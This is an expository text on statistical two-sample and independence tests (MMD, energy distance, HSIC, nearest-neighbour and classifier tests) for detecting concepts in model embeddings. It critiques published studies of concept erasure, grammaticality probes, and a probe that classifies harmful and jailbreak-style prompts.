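$$\widehat{\text{MMD}}^2=\frac{\sum_{i\ne j}k(x_i,x_j)}{m(m-1)}+\frac{\sum_{i\ne j}k(y_i,y_j)}{n(n-1)}-\frac{2\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j)}{mn}.$$

With the linear kernel, this estimate is Chen and Qin's statistic $T_{CQ}$, which leaves out each point's similarity to itself for the same reason. When $P=Q$, the estimate has mean zero, so it is often negative.

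MMD gets its name from an equivalent definition, the largest gap between a function's average over $P$ and its average over $Q$, among all functions of limited size that the kernel can build. The function with the largest gap, called the witness function, has a value at each point $t$ proportional to $\mathbb E\,k(X,t)-\mathbb E\,k(Y,t)$. Evaluating it at each sentence's embedding shows where one class is denser than the other, which a p-value does not show.

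### A worked example with four points

Suppose one class is {0, 1}, the other is {3, 4}, and $\gamma=1$. Each class has one pair of points, with similarity $e^{-1/2}=0.607$. The four pairs between classes are 3, 4, 2 and 3 apart, and their average similarity is 0.039. The estimate is therefore $0.607+0.607-2(0.039)=1.13$, more than half of the maximum of 2.

Four points split into two pairs in only three ways:

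| Split | Similarity within the pairs | Average similarity between them | Estimated MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|
| {0, 1} and {3, 4} | 0.607, 0.607 | 0.039 | 1.13 |
| {0, 3} and {1, 4} | 0.011, 0.011 | 0.337 | −0.65 |
| {0, 4} and {1, 3} | 0.000, 0.135 | 0.309 | −0.48 |

The real split has the highest value of the three, so the permutation p-value is 1/3, and moving the second class farther away would not lower it.

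Gretton and colleagues also derive cut-offs that hold for any distribution and need no shuffling, but these are very conservative. For the unbiased estimate with 100 points per class, the cut-off at the 0.05 level is 0.69. In the toy model with 2,880 dimensions and $\delta=5\sigma$, the MMD² with a sensible bandwidth is only 0.0026, far below that cut-off. A permutation test still detects the difference easily, because shuffling the labels gives values with a standard deviation of about 0.00016.

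### Choosing the bandwidth

The MMD approaches zero when the bandwidth $\gamma$ is near zero, because all distinct points become completely dissimilar, and when it is very large, because they all become alike. As a compromise, Gretton and colleagues set $\gamma$ to the median distance between the pooled points. Shuffling the labels does not change this median, so the permutation test remains valid. *Finite-Sample Unbiased Variance of MMD under Unbalanced Sampling* (2026) still describes this median as a common choice.

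The bandwidth has to suit the scale of the data. In the toy model, points are about $76\sigma$ apart, so a bandwidth of $\sigma$ gives kernel values around $e^{-2880}$, which a computer rounds to zero. Every labelling then has the same MMD.

Using the median distance as the bandwidth can also reduce the test to little more than a comparison of means. This happens when nearly all distances are close to the bandwidth, because the kernel is then almost a linear function of squared distance. This near-linearity explains a finding cited in *Generalized Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2020) that the test's power with a Gaussian kernel does not depend on the bandwidth once the bandwidth exceeds the median.

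The MMD test with the median bandwidth can then miss differences other than a shift in the mean. Suppose both classes have mean zero in 2,880 dimensions. Class A has variance $1.5\sigma^2$ in the first half of the coordinates and $0.5\sigma^2$ in the second half, and class B has the reverse. Comparing a point's squared length in the two halves identifies its class almost without error. But with 100 points per class, the test has only about 7% power. With a bandwidth of $10\sigma$, roughly an eighth of the median, it would detect the difference nearly every time.

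At that smaller bandwidth the MMD² is about $6\times10^{-14}$, compared with $3\times10^{-5}$ at the median. The test still works because the shuffled values shrink even more. The size of an MMD is therefore a poor guide to the size of a difference unless the reader also knows the kernel and the shuffled values.

*Kernel Two-Sample Tests for Manifold Data* (Cheng and Xie, 2021) also found that bandwidths well below the median can do better on images of handwritten digits. No fixed fraction of the median is always best, so a researcher can try several bandwidths and keep the most extreme standardized result, but must then repeat that selection in every shuffle.

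### Learned kernels

A Gaussian kernel has the same width everywhere and in every direction. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, illustrate this limitation with two distributions that each have nine clusters in the same places. In one distribution all the clusters are round, and in the other each is stretched in its own way. A test that uses a single bandwidth needs many samples to tell the two distributions apart.

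Their alternative passes the points through a neural network $\phi$ first:

$$k(x,y)=\big[(1-\epsilon)\,\kappa(\phi(x),\phi(y))+\epsilon\big]\,q(x,y),$$

where $\kappa$ and $q$ are simple kernels such as Gaussians. The small constant $\epsilon$ ensures that the original points still count if the network discards something important. Training maximizes the MMD² divided by the standard deviation of its estimate, which for large samples approximately maximizes power. Maximizing the MMD² alone would not work, because multiplying the kernel by 1,000 raises it without changing the test.

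Liu and colleagues train the kernel on one part of the data and run the permutation test on the rest, because reusing the same points would require retraining the network for every shuffle. In their experiments on simulated data, particle physics and images, learned kernels beat simple ones. But with 100 sentences per class, a split leaves perhaps 50 for training and 50 for testing, and a plain Gaussian kernel on all 100 may well have more power. Selecting only a bandwidth by the same criterion is a less demanding compromise. Liu and colleagues also prove that a test based on a classifier's accuracy is nearly a special case of an MMD test.

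### Energy distance

The energy distance needs no bandwidth. It is

$$D_E=2\,\mathbb E\lVert X-Y\rVert-\mathbb E\lVert X-X'\rVert-\mathbb E\lVert Y-Y'\rVert,$$

and it is positive whenever $P\neq Q$, provided that the average distances are finite. For the four points above it is $2(3)-1-1=4$.

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers developed energy distance and MMD separately. Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2013) proved in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* that the energy distance is an MMD with a particular kernel. This is plausible from the formulas, since replacing $k(x,y)$ with $-\lVert x-y\rVert$ in the MMD formula gives $D_E$. Raising the distances to a different exponent between 0 and 2 gives related tests, some of them more powerful. With an exponent of exactly 2, the formula reduces to twice the squared distance between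 the means, so the test can detect only a difference in means.

With Euclidean distance and classes of the same size, the distance ratio $R$ and the estimated energy distance have identical permutation p-values. Shuffling the labels changes how the total distance divides into within-class and between-class parts, but not the total, so the two statistics rise and fall together. Cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance between vectors scaled to length 1, so the same test with cosine distances only compares the means of the scaled embeddings.

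### HSIC

Labels are not always two classes. A tweet might have a toxicity score from 0 to 100, or one of 20 topics. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures dependence between embeddings and labels of any kind. It is the squared MMD between the joint distribution of embeddings and labels and the distribution they would have if they were independent. For $N$ examples, the estimate is

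$$\text{HSIC}=\frac1{N^2}\operatorname{tr}(KHLH).$$

$K$ contains the kernel values between embeddings, $L$ contains those between labels, and $H=I-\frac1N\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$ subtracts row and column averages. The HSIC estimate is large if examples with similar embeddings tend to have similar labels. With characteristic kernels, the true HSIC is zero only if embeddings and labels are independent. Sejdinovic and colleagues also show that distance covariance is the corresponding measure based on distances.

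With two classes, HSIC reduces to MMD. Let the label kernel be 1 for two examples of the same class and 0 otherwise, and let $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ be the shares of the classes. The centred label matrix is then $HLH=2aa^\top$, where $a$ has the entry $\pi_0$ for each example in class 1 and $-\pi_1$ for each example in class 0. Multiplying out gives

$$\text{HSIC}=2\,\pi_0^2\,\pi_1^2\;\text{MMD}^2,$$

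with the version of MMD² that includes each point's similarity to itself. For balanced classes HSIC is one eighth of MMD². Shuffling does not change the class shares, so the two statistics give the same p-value.

### Tests based on nearest neighbours

Graph-based tests use only information about which points are close to each other. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (Stolte, Kappenberg and colleagues, 2023) reviews 118 ways to compare datasets, including more than a dozen of this type.

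The Friedman-Rafsky test, from 1979, builds a minimum spanning tree, the set of lines between points that connects them all with the smallest total length. The statistic is the number of lines that join points of different classes, and a low number indicates separation. For the four points above, the tree runs 0–1–3–4 and only the middle line joins different classes. The other two splits give two and three such lines, so the p-value is again 1/3. With 100 points per class, the expected number under the null hypothesis is 100 of 199 lines.

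The nearest-neighbour test, which Mark Schilling and Norbert Henze developed in the 1980s, counts how often a point's nearest neighbours belong to its own class. With 100 points per class and no difference between the classes, the expected share of same-class neighbours is 99/199, just under half. In the toy model at $\delta=5\sigma$, counting only the single nearest neighbour gives a share a little over 60%, which is three to four standard errors above chance. The test usually detects the difference, but by a smaller margin than the 16 standard errors of the distance ratio. Its advantage is that a few extremely distant points barely affect it.

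Both tests can fail badly when the classes differ in spread. Consider two high-dimensional clouds of 100 points each, with the same mean but one twice as wide as the other. In units of $\sigma\sqrt d$, two points from the tight cloud are about 1.4 apart, a tight and a wide point 2.2, and two wide points 2.8. Every point's nearest neighbour is therefore in the tight cloud, so all the tight points and none of the wide points have a neighbour of their own class, which is 50% overall. In the spanning tree, 99 lines join the tight points to each other, and another 100 each join a wide point to a tight one. Those 100 lines between classes are exactly the number expected if the distributions were the same, although a point's distance from the centre identifies its class almost perfectly.

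MMD and energy distance easily detect this difference. Counting the lines within each class separately lets the spanning-tree test detect it too, because the counts are 99 and 0, far from the expected 49.5 each. A 2017 test by Chen and Friedman uses these two counts.

### Why power can fall in high dimensions

Kernel and distance tests can lose power in high dimensions, though researchers used to believe otherwise. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, trace this belief partly to a confusion between estimating MMD and testing whether it is zero. The error of the estimate shrinks with the sample size at the same rate in any number of dimensions, but if the MMD itself shrinks as dimensions are added, it becomes harder to distinguish from zero.

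The other source of confusion was the design of simulations. Some experiments compared a Gaussian centred at the origin with one centred at $(1,1,\dots,1)$. Each new coordinate widens the gap between the means, so the classes become easier to distinguish. Reddi and colleagues propose keeping the KL divergence constant instead, for example by centring the second Gaussian at $(1,0,\dots,0)$. With this design, power fell at every bandwidth they tried as the dimension grew.

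They also calculate the MMD for spherical Gaussians. To a good approximation,

$$\text{MMD}^2\approx\frac{\delta^2}{\gamma^2\,(1+2\sigma^2/\gamma^2)^{d/2+1}}.$$

The median heuristic makes $\gamma^2$ about $2d\sigma^2$, and the MMD² then falls in proportion to $1/d$. The values under shuffled labels shrink more slowly, in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$, so the test loses power as the dimension grows. With $\delta=\sigma$ and 100 points per class, power is close to 100% in 10 dimensions, 90% in 100, 30% in 1,000 and 16% in 2,880. The best possible classifier is right 69% of the time in all four cases.

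An MMD near zero in high dimensions can still be informative. Bischoff and colleagues compared Gaussians whose means differ by one standard deviation in a single coordinate, using 10,000 samples and one bandwidth for all dimensions. As the number of dimensions rose towards 1,000, the MMD no longer visibly separated the two distributions, while a classifier still did. But they compared the raw MMD values and did not run a test. With that many samples and a bandwidth near the median, the MMD in 1,000 dimensions would be more than 100 standard deviations above its average when samples are shuffled between the two groups.

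### Embeddings with few effective dimensions

The toy model is pessimistic because its noise fills all 2,880 dimensions equally. Cheng and Xie study data that lie on or near a curved, low-dimensional surface inside a larger space, and mention features from deep networks as an example. They prove that the sample size needed for a powerful kernel test depends on the dimension of the surface, not that of the larger space, as long as the noise in each of the larger space's $m$ coordinates stays below roughly $\gamma/\sqrt m$. *Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression* (2018) has a similar result for tests that compare the classes around a given point.

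Suppose 50 directions of the toy model keep the standard deviation $\sigma$ and the other 2,830 have theirs reduced to $0.1\sigma$. If the means differ by $\sigma$ along one of those 50 directions, the power with 100 points per class rises from 16% to about 97%.

The gain depends on which directions separate the concept. Suppose the means instead differ by $0.5\sigma$ along one of the low-variance directions, where this equals five standard deviations and is enough to classify with 99.4% accuracy. The test still has only about 30% power, because variation along the main directions dominates every distance. Low intrinsic dimension therefore makes kernel tests much more useful for concepts that account for a good part of the variation in the embeddings, but helps much less with subtle ones.

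### Testing whether a concept has been erased

LEACE erases only the information about a concept that linear probes can use. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, try to remove the rest as well. Their encoder compresses each embedding into a code of 512 numbers, and a decoder reconstructs the embedding from the code and the concept label. Training penalizes both reconstruction errors and the HSIC between code and label, which favors codes that keep everything except the concept.

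In one experiment, Simai and colleagues tested whether BERT embeddings of tweets were independent of a dialect label before and after erasure. The label, African-American or Standard American English, serves as a proxy for race. They ran HSIC on held-out data with a Gaussian kernel, 500 permutations and a cut-off of 0.05, and repeated the test on 20 non-overlapping subsamples at each sample size. They used two datasets, each named after its other label, which is whether a tweet mentions another user in one and whether its sentiment is happy or sad in the other.

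| Dataset | Embeddings | Rejections at 1,000 points | At 2,000 | At 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAL-MENTION | original | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DIAL-MENTION | after erasure | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| DIAL-SENTIMENT | original | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DIAL-SENTIMENT | after erasure | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

The encoder was the same throughout, and only the sample size changed. With 1,000 tweets per test, none of the 40 tests rejected independence, so a researcher with only those results could easily conclude that the concept was gone. With 5,000 tweets per test, that conclusion is untenable, because the probability of ten or more rejections in 20 tests would be around one in 100 million if code and label were independent.

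A small fixed dependence can roughly explain this pattern. The noise in HSIC is inversely proportional to the sample size, so a signal of two standard deviations at 5,000 points is 0.4 standard deviations at 1,000. Under a normal approximation, the power for DIAL-MENTION would be about 65% at 5,000 points, 20% at 2,000 and 11% at 1,000. With 11% power, 20 tests in a row would all fail to reject about 10% of the time. At 10,000 points, nearly every test should reject.

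The erasure removed a great deal, with HSIC falling by a factor of at least 84 on DIAL-MENTION and 67 on DIAL-SENTIMENT. But these factors do not measure how much information is left, because HSIC depends on the kernel and the geometry of the space, and the code is a different space from the original embeddings.

The test may also have been too lenient, because training had reduced an approximation of the same statistic, with the same type of kernel. Using held-out tweets protects against overfitting to particular examples, but not against an encoder that hides the concept from this kernel in particular. Probe results support this suspicion for DIAL-MENTION. On the erased codes, a nearest-neighbour classifier reached 57.3% accuracy and a support vector machine 56.0%, compared with 50.1% for guessing the more common label. For DIAL-SENTIMENT, all the probes were within about a percentage point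 of guessing, yet HSIC rejected independence in half of the largest subsamples. The two methods therefore missed different things, although the probes also had separate training data.

Gretton and colleagues show that at any fixed sample size, every test has some differences it cannot reliably detect. For example, suppose we draw 10,000 points from $P$ and let $Q$ be the uniform distribution over those points. The two distributions are very different, since $Q$ can only produce those 10,000 points. But a sample of 100 from $Q$ has no repeats about 61% of the time, and it then looks exactly like a sample from $P$.

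Evidence that a concept is nearly gone requires a different null hypothesis. An equivalence test assumes that the difference is at least as large as some margin, and rejecting that assumption supports the claim that the difference is smaller. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) develops this approach for kernel statistics. The analyst has to choose the margin in advance, which is difficult in units of MMD. In the toy model with the median bandwidth, a flat boundary separates the classes with 99.4% accuracy when MMD² is only 0.0026.

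## Classifiers used as statistical tests

Accuracy is easier to interpret than an MMD value. If a probe correctly sorts 75% of new tweets into hateful and harmless, readers can see roughly how well it separates the classes. Adding a p-value turns the probe into a two-sample test.

### A probe with a test set is a two-sample test

If hateful and harmless tweets had identical distributions of embeddings, no classifier could label new tweets better than a coin toss. Accuracy reliably above 50% on held-out tweets is therefore evidence that the distributions differ. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, develop this idea into the classifier two-sample test (C2ST):

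1. Label the embeddings of one class 0 and those of the other class 1.
2. Shuffle the examples and split them into a training set and a test set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.
5. Compare the accuracy with its distribution under the null hypothesis.

With equally common classes and independent test examples, the last step needs no shuffling of labels. Under the null hypothesis, each of the $n_{\text{te}}$ predictions is right with probability 1/2, so the number of correct predictions follows a binomial distribution. The accuracy then has mean 1/2 and standard deviation $1/(2\sqrt{n_{\text{te}}})$, and the p-value for $c$ correct predictions is

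$$p=\sum_{k=c}^{n_{\text{te}}}\binom{n_{\text{te}}}{k}2^{-n_{\text{te}}}.$$

If 60% of the tweets are harmless, a classifier can reach 60% accuracy by labeling every tweet harmless. Averaging the accuracies on the two classes avoids this, because the chance level is then 50% whatever the class sizes.

The test set has to be separate from the training set because, with a few hundred points in thousands of dimensions, some boundary fits almost any labelling. The analyst can try any number of layers and settings within the training set, but picking the layer with the best test accuracy makes the p-value invalid.

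The null hypothesis is that $P=Q$, but the classifier determines which differences the test can detect. A linear probe trained with cross-entropy detects no difference in the earlier example, where one class lies at −3 and +3 and the other at 0. Lopez-Paz and Oquab used a neural network with one hidden layer of 20 units. In one experiment, they used it to distinguish machine-learning papers on Bayesian methods from papers on deep learning, with 216 test examples. The C2ST detected the difference every time, while an MMD test that used all pairs of points detected it 91% of the time.

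### Similar p-values, different separation

Suppose one probe gets 57% of 200 held-out tweets right and another gets 51% of 10,000. The one-sided p-values are about 0.03 and 0.02, so the evidence against the null hypothesis is similar.

In the toy model, a best accuracy of 57% corresponds to class means 0.35 standard deviations apart, while a best accuracy of 51% corresponds to means only 0.05 apart. The 95% confidence interval for the first probe's accuracy runs from about 50% to 64%, so that probe could be nearly useless or moderately good. The second probe's interval is 50% to 52%. The larger study has shown fairly conclusively that its probe is almost useless for classifying individual tweets, although a better probe might do more with the same embeddings.

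### Why cross-validation needs a permutation test

Researchers with little data often use cross-validation. They divide the data into, say, five parts (folds). For each fold, they train a classifier on the other four and test it on that fold, then pool the results. Every example gets a held-out prediction, but the predictions are not independent, because each example also helps train the classifiers tested on the other folds. The binomial formula assumes independence, so it is not valid for the pooled predictions.

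Cross-validated accuracy can vary more than the binomial formula assumes, even with two folds. Suppose the classes are identical, and the classifier assigns each point to the nearer class mean. A classifier trained on the first half of the data does well on the second if the chance differences between the class means point the same way in both halves. The accuracy after the halves swap roles depends on the same coincidence, so the two accuracies are correlated, at about $2/\pi=0.64$ in the high-dimensional toy model. The variance of the pooled accuracy is therefore 1.64 times what the binomial formula assumes, and a test at the 0.05 level rejects about 10% of the time. Five or ten folds give the same figure.

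A permutation test solves this by shuffling the labels and repeating the entire cross-validation, including any tuning, for each shuffle. *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two-Sample Testing* (Kim, Ramdas and colleagues, 2021) calls this sort of procedure full permutation when it is applied to a single split. The paper also describes half-permutation, which keeps the trained classifier and shuffles only the test labels. Both are valid for a single split, and half-permutation takes much less compute. However, half-permutation does not carry over to cross-validation, because every example is used for training at some point.

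### How much power accuracy costs

If the classifier's true accuracy is $\tfrac12+\epsilon$, Lopez-Paz and Oquab show that the power at the 0.05 level is approximately

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\epsilon\sqrt{n_{\text{te}}}-1.645/2}{\sqrt{1/4-\epsilon^2}}\right).$$

More test data increases $n_{\text{te}}$, but more training data usually increases $\epsilon$. The values below are for the toy model in 2,880 dimensions with $\delta=2\sigma$, 100 sentences per class and a nearest-mean classifier. The best possible accuracy is 84%.

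| Training sentences | Test sentences | Expected accuracy | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 180 | 53% | 22% |
| 100 | 100 | 57% | 42% |
| 180 | 20 | 60% | 21% |

The train-test split that gives the most accurate probe gives the statistical test the lowest power. Kim and colleagues prove that when the covariance matrix is known, an even split is best for linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which classifies along Fisher's direction. They do not know whether this holds when the covariance must be estimated.

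Their most general result applies to any classifier. If the classifier's true accuracy stays above 50% by some fixed amount as the data grow, the power of the test approaches 100%. This also holds for permutation tests, where 20 shuffles are enough at the 0.05 level.

They make a more precise comparison for Gaussian classes with a shared covariance matrix, in a setting where the dimension grows in proportion to the sample size and the best accuracy approaches 50%. The accuracy test can still have useful power there, because many barely informative predictions can add up to strong evidence. Its power depends on the gap, the covariance and the dimension in the same way as that of the corresponding Hotelling-type test, but it needs at least $\sqrt\pi\approx1.77$ times as much data. In the example above, Bai and Saranadasa's test of the means has 84% power with 200 sentences, while the accuracy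 test would need about 354 for the same power.

In the toy model, two steps increase the required sample size. Setting aside half the data for training multiplies it by $\sqrt2\approx1.41$, and reducing every score to "right" or "wrong" multiplies it by another $\sqrt{\pi/2}\approx1.25$.

Kim and colleagues recommend a specialized statistic when data are scarce and the analyst can say what kind of difference matters. They recommend a flexible classifier when data are plentiful or highly structured and the difference is hard to specify in advance. Their advice favours a direct test of the means when there are 100 tweets per class and the question is about means.

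### Accuracy as an MMD, and when to use scores instead

The accuracy test is also a kernel test. Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's score, with positive values meaning class 1. Liu and colleagues use the kernel

$$k(x,y)=\tfrac14\,\mathbf 1[f(x)>0]\;\mathbf 1[f(y)>0],$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. This kernel has a single feature, which is 1/2 for points classified as class 1 and 0 for all others. The MMD is the difference between the average features of the two classes:

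$$\text{MMD}=\tfrac12\big|\Pr(f(X)>0)-\Pr(f(Y)>0)\big|=\big|\text{accuracy}-\tfrac12\big|.$$

The C2ST is an MMD test with a learned kernel that reduces each embedding to one bit. The usual C2ST counts only accuracy above 50% as evidence, but the MMD ignores whether accuracy is above or below 50%, so 43% accuracy gives the same value as 57%.

A point just over the boundary has the same effect on this statistic as one far from it. Liu and colleagues argue that ignoring the classifier's confidence greatly increases the variance. Replacing the kernel with $f(x)f(y)$ gives a test of the difference between the mean scores of the two classes. In the 200-sentence example with an even split, this raises the power from a little over 40% to nearly 60%. *Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression* reports a similar advantage for a test based on LDA's estimated class probabilities. In simulations,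 this test matched the power of Hotelling's test, while tests based on in-sample or cross-validated accuracy had less power.

The mean score can be slightly worse than accuracy when the data have heavy tails, because a few extreme scores add so much noise. Kim and colleagues find that the efficiency of accuracy relative to a test of the means rises from 0.56 for Gaussian data to as much as 0.75 for the heaviest-tailed t-distributions they consider. In the toy setting, the relative efficiency of the mean score stays at 0.71.

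Ranking the scores, as the AUROC does, is a good compromise. The AUROC is equivalent to the Mann-Whitney test, a classical rank test. For Gaussian classes with a small gap, it needs only about 2% more data than the mean score, and outliers have little influence on it. It also does not depend on the threshold, so it is the better choice when a probe ranks examples well but puts its threshold in the wrong place.

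Liu and colleagues' deep kernels outperformed the mean-score test in their experiments. A C2ST has to learn its whole decision function from the training data, whereas a deep kernel learns only a useful representation from that data. The MMD then finds the direction of the difference in the test data.

### Psychological word lists

Sutton and Cristianini (2020), in *On the Learnability of Concepts*, applied this approach to older word embeddings. They took ten lists of 54 to 908 words, on subjects such as anger, work and family, from LIWC, a collection that psychologists use to measure emotions and concerns in text. For each list, they trained a linear classifier on half of its words and an equal number of words outside it, then tested the classifier on the other half and a new set of outside words. They repeated this 1,000 times and averaged the results.

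In GloVe embeddings, the average accuracy was between 88% and 94%. Sutton and Cristianini also ran the same procedure on 1,000 random lists of 400 words. The best of these reached 54.7%, so they report $p<0.001$ for every LIWC list. With embeddings made of random numbers, accuracy was about 50%.

All these accuracies are for held-out words, and Sutton and Cristianini did not treat the 1,000 overlapping splits as independent evidence. The random lists were much longer than the 54-word family list, but this hardly affects the comparison. Even with lists that short, the best of 1,000 random results would typically be around 72%, compared with 88% for family.

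The choice of negative examples is a bigger problem. Sutton and Cristianini drew them at random from the whole vocabulary, which contains many rare words, while LIWC words are mostly common. A classifier could therefore do well partly by recognizing common words. Random lists do not control for this, because their words are as rare as the negative examples. Comparing "anger" words with other words of similar frequency would better test whether the embeddings represent anger.

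Among embeddings trained on the same Wikipedia text, fastText had a higher AUROC than GloVe on eight of the ten lists, and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test gave $p=0.0088$. The test assumes the ten lists are independent, but they overlap. "Hate", for instance, is in both the anger list and the negative-emotion list. The p-value therefore overstates the evidence that fastText is better.

### Grammaticality

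Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, asked whether 25 language models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. They used mass-mean probes, whose direction is the difference between the two class means. In their first experiment, they trained the probes on examples from linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested them on 67 datasets from the BLiMP benchmark. Each dataset has 2,000 sentences and covers one grammatical contrast, such as "These dogs like to jump" against "These dogs likes to jump".

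Each probe was compared with null probes, which Li and Kim trained in the same way on shuffled labels. They ran both kinds 100 times on different random subsets of 1,600 training sentences. A probe counted as successful if it met two conditions:

- Its accuracies were significantly higher than those of the null probes in a Welch's t-test, after a Holm-Bonferroni correction for multiple tests.
- Its mean accuracy was at least 5 percentage points higher.

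The share of datasets with a successful probe ranged from 13.4% for the smallest model, Pythia-14m, to 94.0% for Qwen3-14B. Testing on a different benchmark, BLiMP, gives stronger evidence than testing on an ordinary held-out split, because quirks of the training sentences don't help a probe unless BLiMP shares them.

The t-test is less convincing. It treats the 100 runs as independent, but they all draw on the same 4,066 training sentences and use the same test sentences. Suppose accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 points across runs and the real probes average 1 point higher. With 10 runs per group, the one-sided p-value is about 0.14, and with 100 runs it is below 0.001. Li and Kim could make almost any gap significant by running the code more often, without collecting new sentences. The standard error from having 2,000 test sentences is about 1.1 points, and more runs do not reduce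 it. The Holm-Bonferroni correction does not solve this problem, because it adjusts for the number of tests and assumes each p-value is valid.

Counting how many null probes do as well as a typical real one would be better than comparing only the group means, because the means hide the spread in null accuracies. A null probe's direction is random, but it can line up with the grammatical contrast by chance, so its accuracy may be well above or below 50%.

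The 5-point margin is therefore the more important safeguard. Li and Kim based it on a control in which they trained probes on the token just before a sentence becomes ungrammatical, where there is no grammatical difference to find. The gap between real and null probes ranged from −2.62 to 1.65 points, so the margin is about twice the largest deviation. It is also more than four times the standard error for 2,000 independent sentences, although BLiMP's sentences come in matched pairs and are probably less informative than independent ones.

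A high success rate is possible without wide separation. In the five models with the strongest results, successful English probes averaged 66.6% accuracy, which in the toy model corresponds to means about 0.9 standard deviations apart. Li and Kim did not tune the layer and deliberately used a simple probe, so a better probe might well find more separation.

To check whether the probes were just detecting improbable sentences, one experiment trained them on unlikely grammatical sentences and likely ungrammatical ones, reversing the usual association between grammaticality and probability. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model, so sentence probability probably doesn't explain most of the separation.

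### Scientific fields and harmful prompts

In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied how 11 models represent abstracts from six scientific fields. For each of the 15 pairs of fields, they fitted a support vector machine, a linear classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin. They penalized errors extremely heavily and called a pair separable if the classifier made none. They describe no held-out split for this analysis, so the accuracies apply to the abstracts used for fitting.

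Cover's theorem shows that chance still cannot explain the result. Even the smallest pair had 31,324 abstracts, and the widest model had 5,120 dimensions. With about six abstracts per dimension, the probability that a random labelling is separable is practically zero. The perfect fits are therefore very strong evidence that the embeddings and fields are related, but they do not show how accurately the classifiers would label new abstracts. If the labelling were a typical separable one, error-free boundaries could disagree about the class of about 20% of new points.

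The comparison between models is harder to interpret. Saglam and colleagues report that larger models separate the fields better, but larger models also tend to have more dimensions:

| Dimensions | Model | Separable pairs (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | GPT-2 | 0 |
| 1,024 | GPT-2 Medium | 0 |
| 1,280 | GPT-2 Large | 5 |
| 1,600 | GPT-2 XL | 8 |
| 2,304 | Gemma 2-2B | 13 |
| 3,072 | Llama 3.2-3B | 14 |
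| 3,584 | Gemma 2-9B | 14 |
| 4,096 | GPT-J, Mistral-7B | 14 each |
| 4,096 | Llama 3.1-8B | 15 |
| 5,120 | Mistral-24B | 15 |

The number of pairs separated without error never falls as the embedding dimension rises. GPT-J, from 2021, does as well as Mistral-7B, from 2023, which has the same dimension. Extra dimensions make any finite dataset easier to fit, so the trend could occur even if the larger models represented the fields no better. Requiring zero errors also exaggerates the differences between models, since GPT-2 separates no pair perfectly but still averages 96.7% accuracy in its best layer. Held-out accuracy would be a fairer comparison.

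Saglam and colleagues did use held-out data for their second main result, a probe for harmful prompts. They trained a six-layer neural network on the final-layer embeddings of Llama 3.1-8B Instruct to sort prompts into four classes, based on whether they were benign or harmful and whether they were direct or written in the style of a jailbreak (an attempt to get around a model's safety training). Its accuracy on 4,210 test prompts was 94.1%.

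This average combines classes with very different accuracies. The probe classified all 2,000 direct prompts correctly. Among the jailbreak-style prompts, it recognized 92% of the harmful ones as harmful but only 74% of the benign ones as benign. Averaging the two gives 83%, well above the 50% expected by chance. But 2,000 of the 2,210 jailbreak-style prompts were harmful, so always answering "harmful" would be correct for 90.5% of them, slightly more than the probe's 90.1%. The embeddings clearly contain information about harmful intent even in disguised prompts, but the headline accuracy is high in large part because the direct prompts were far easier to classify.

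## Tests for structure when no concept labels are given

The tests described so far need labels because they compare one class with another. When there are no labels, an analyst has to define what an unstructured embedding space would look like and then test whether the real one differs from it. The definition matters because a cloud of embeddings can differ from a sphere, a smooth surface or a Gaussian for many reasons, and only some of them involve concepts.

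### A cloud with no preferred direction

CLIP is a model that embeds images and text in the same space, so that a photograph lands near its caption. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, test whether its image embeddings favour certain directions. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the paper in 2026. The null hypothesis is rotational invariance: turning the whole cloud by any rotation leaves its distribution unchanged. A spherical Gaussian has this property. A stretched Gaussian does not, although it need not contain any concepts, so the procedure removes stretching first:

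1. Put the $n$ embeddings in the rows of a matrix $A$, rescale its rows and columns, and compute the singular value decomposition $A=UDV^\top$.
2. Keep $k$ columns of $U$, leaving out the first, which mostly reflects the average embedding. Each row now holds one image's coordinates along $k$ directions, all with the same spread.
3. Compute a test statistic.
4. Turn every row by its own random rotation and compute the statistic again. Repeat many times to get the null distribution.

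Each point has to be rotated independently because rotating the whole cloud together would preserve its structure, including any clusters. Independent random rotations keep each point's distance from the origin but randomize its direction, which breaks up the clusters. If the null hypothesis is true, the directions were already random, so the rotations don't change the statistic's distribution.

Zhao and colleagues use two statistics. One is the average size of the kurtosis,

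$$TS_1=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big|\text{kurtosis}(U_{\cdot j})\big|,$$

where kurtosis is the average fourth power of the standardized coordinate minus 3, which makes it 0 for a Gaussian. The other comes from Varimax, an old method in factor analysis. It searches over all rotations $R$ of the $k$ directions:

$$TS_2=\max_R\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(UR)_{ij}^4-\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(UR)_{ij}^2\Big)^2\right].$$

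The bracketed term is the variance of the squared coordinates in one column. It is large when a few images have large coordinates and the rest are near zero. The analyst repeats this search for every rotated dataset.

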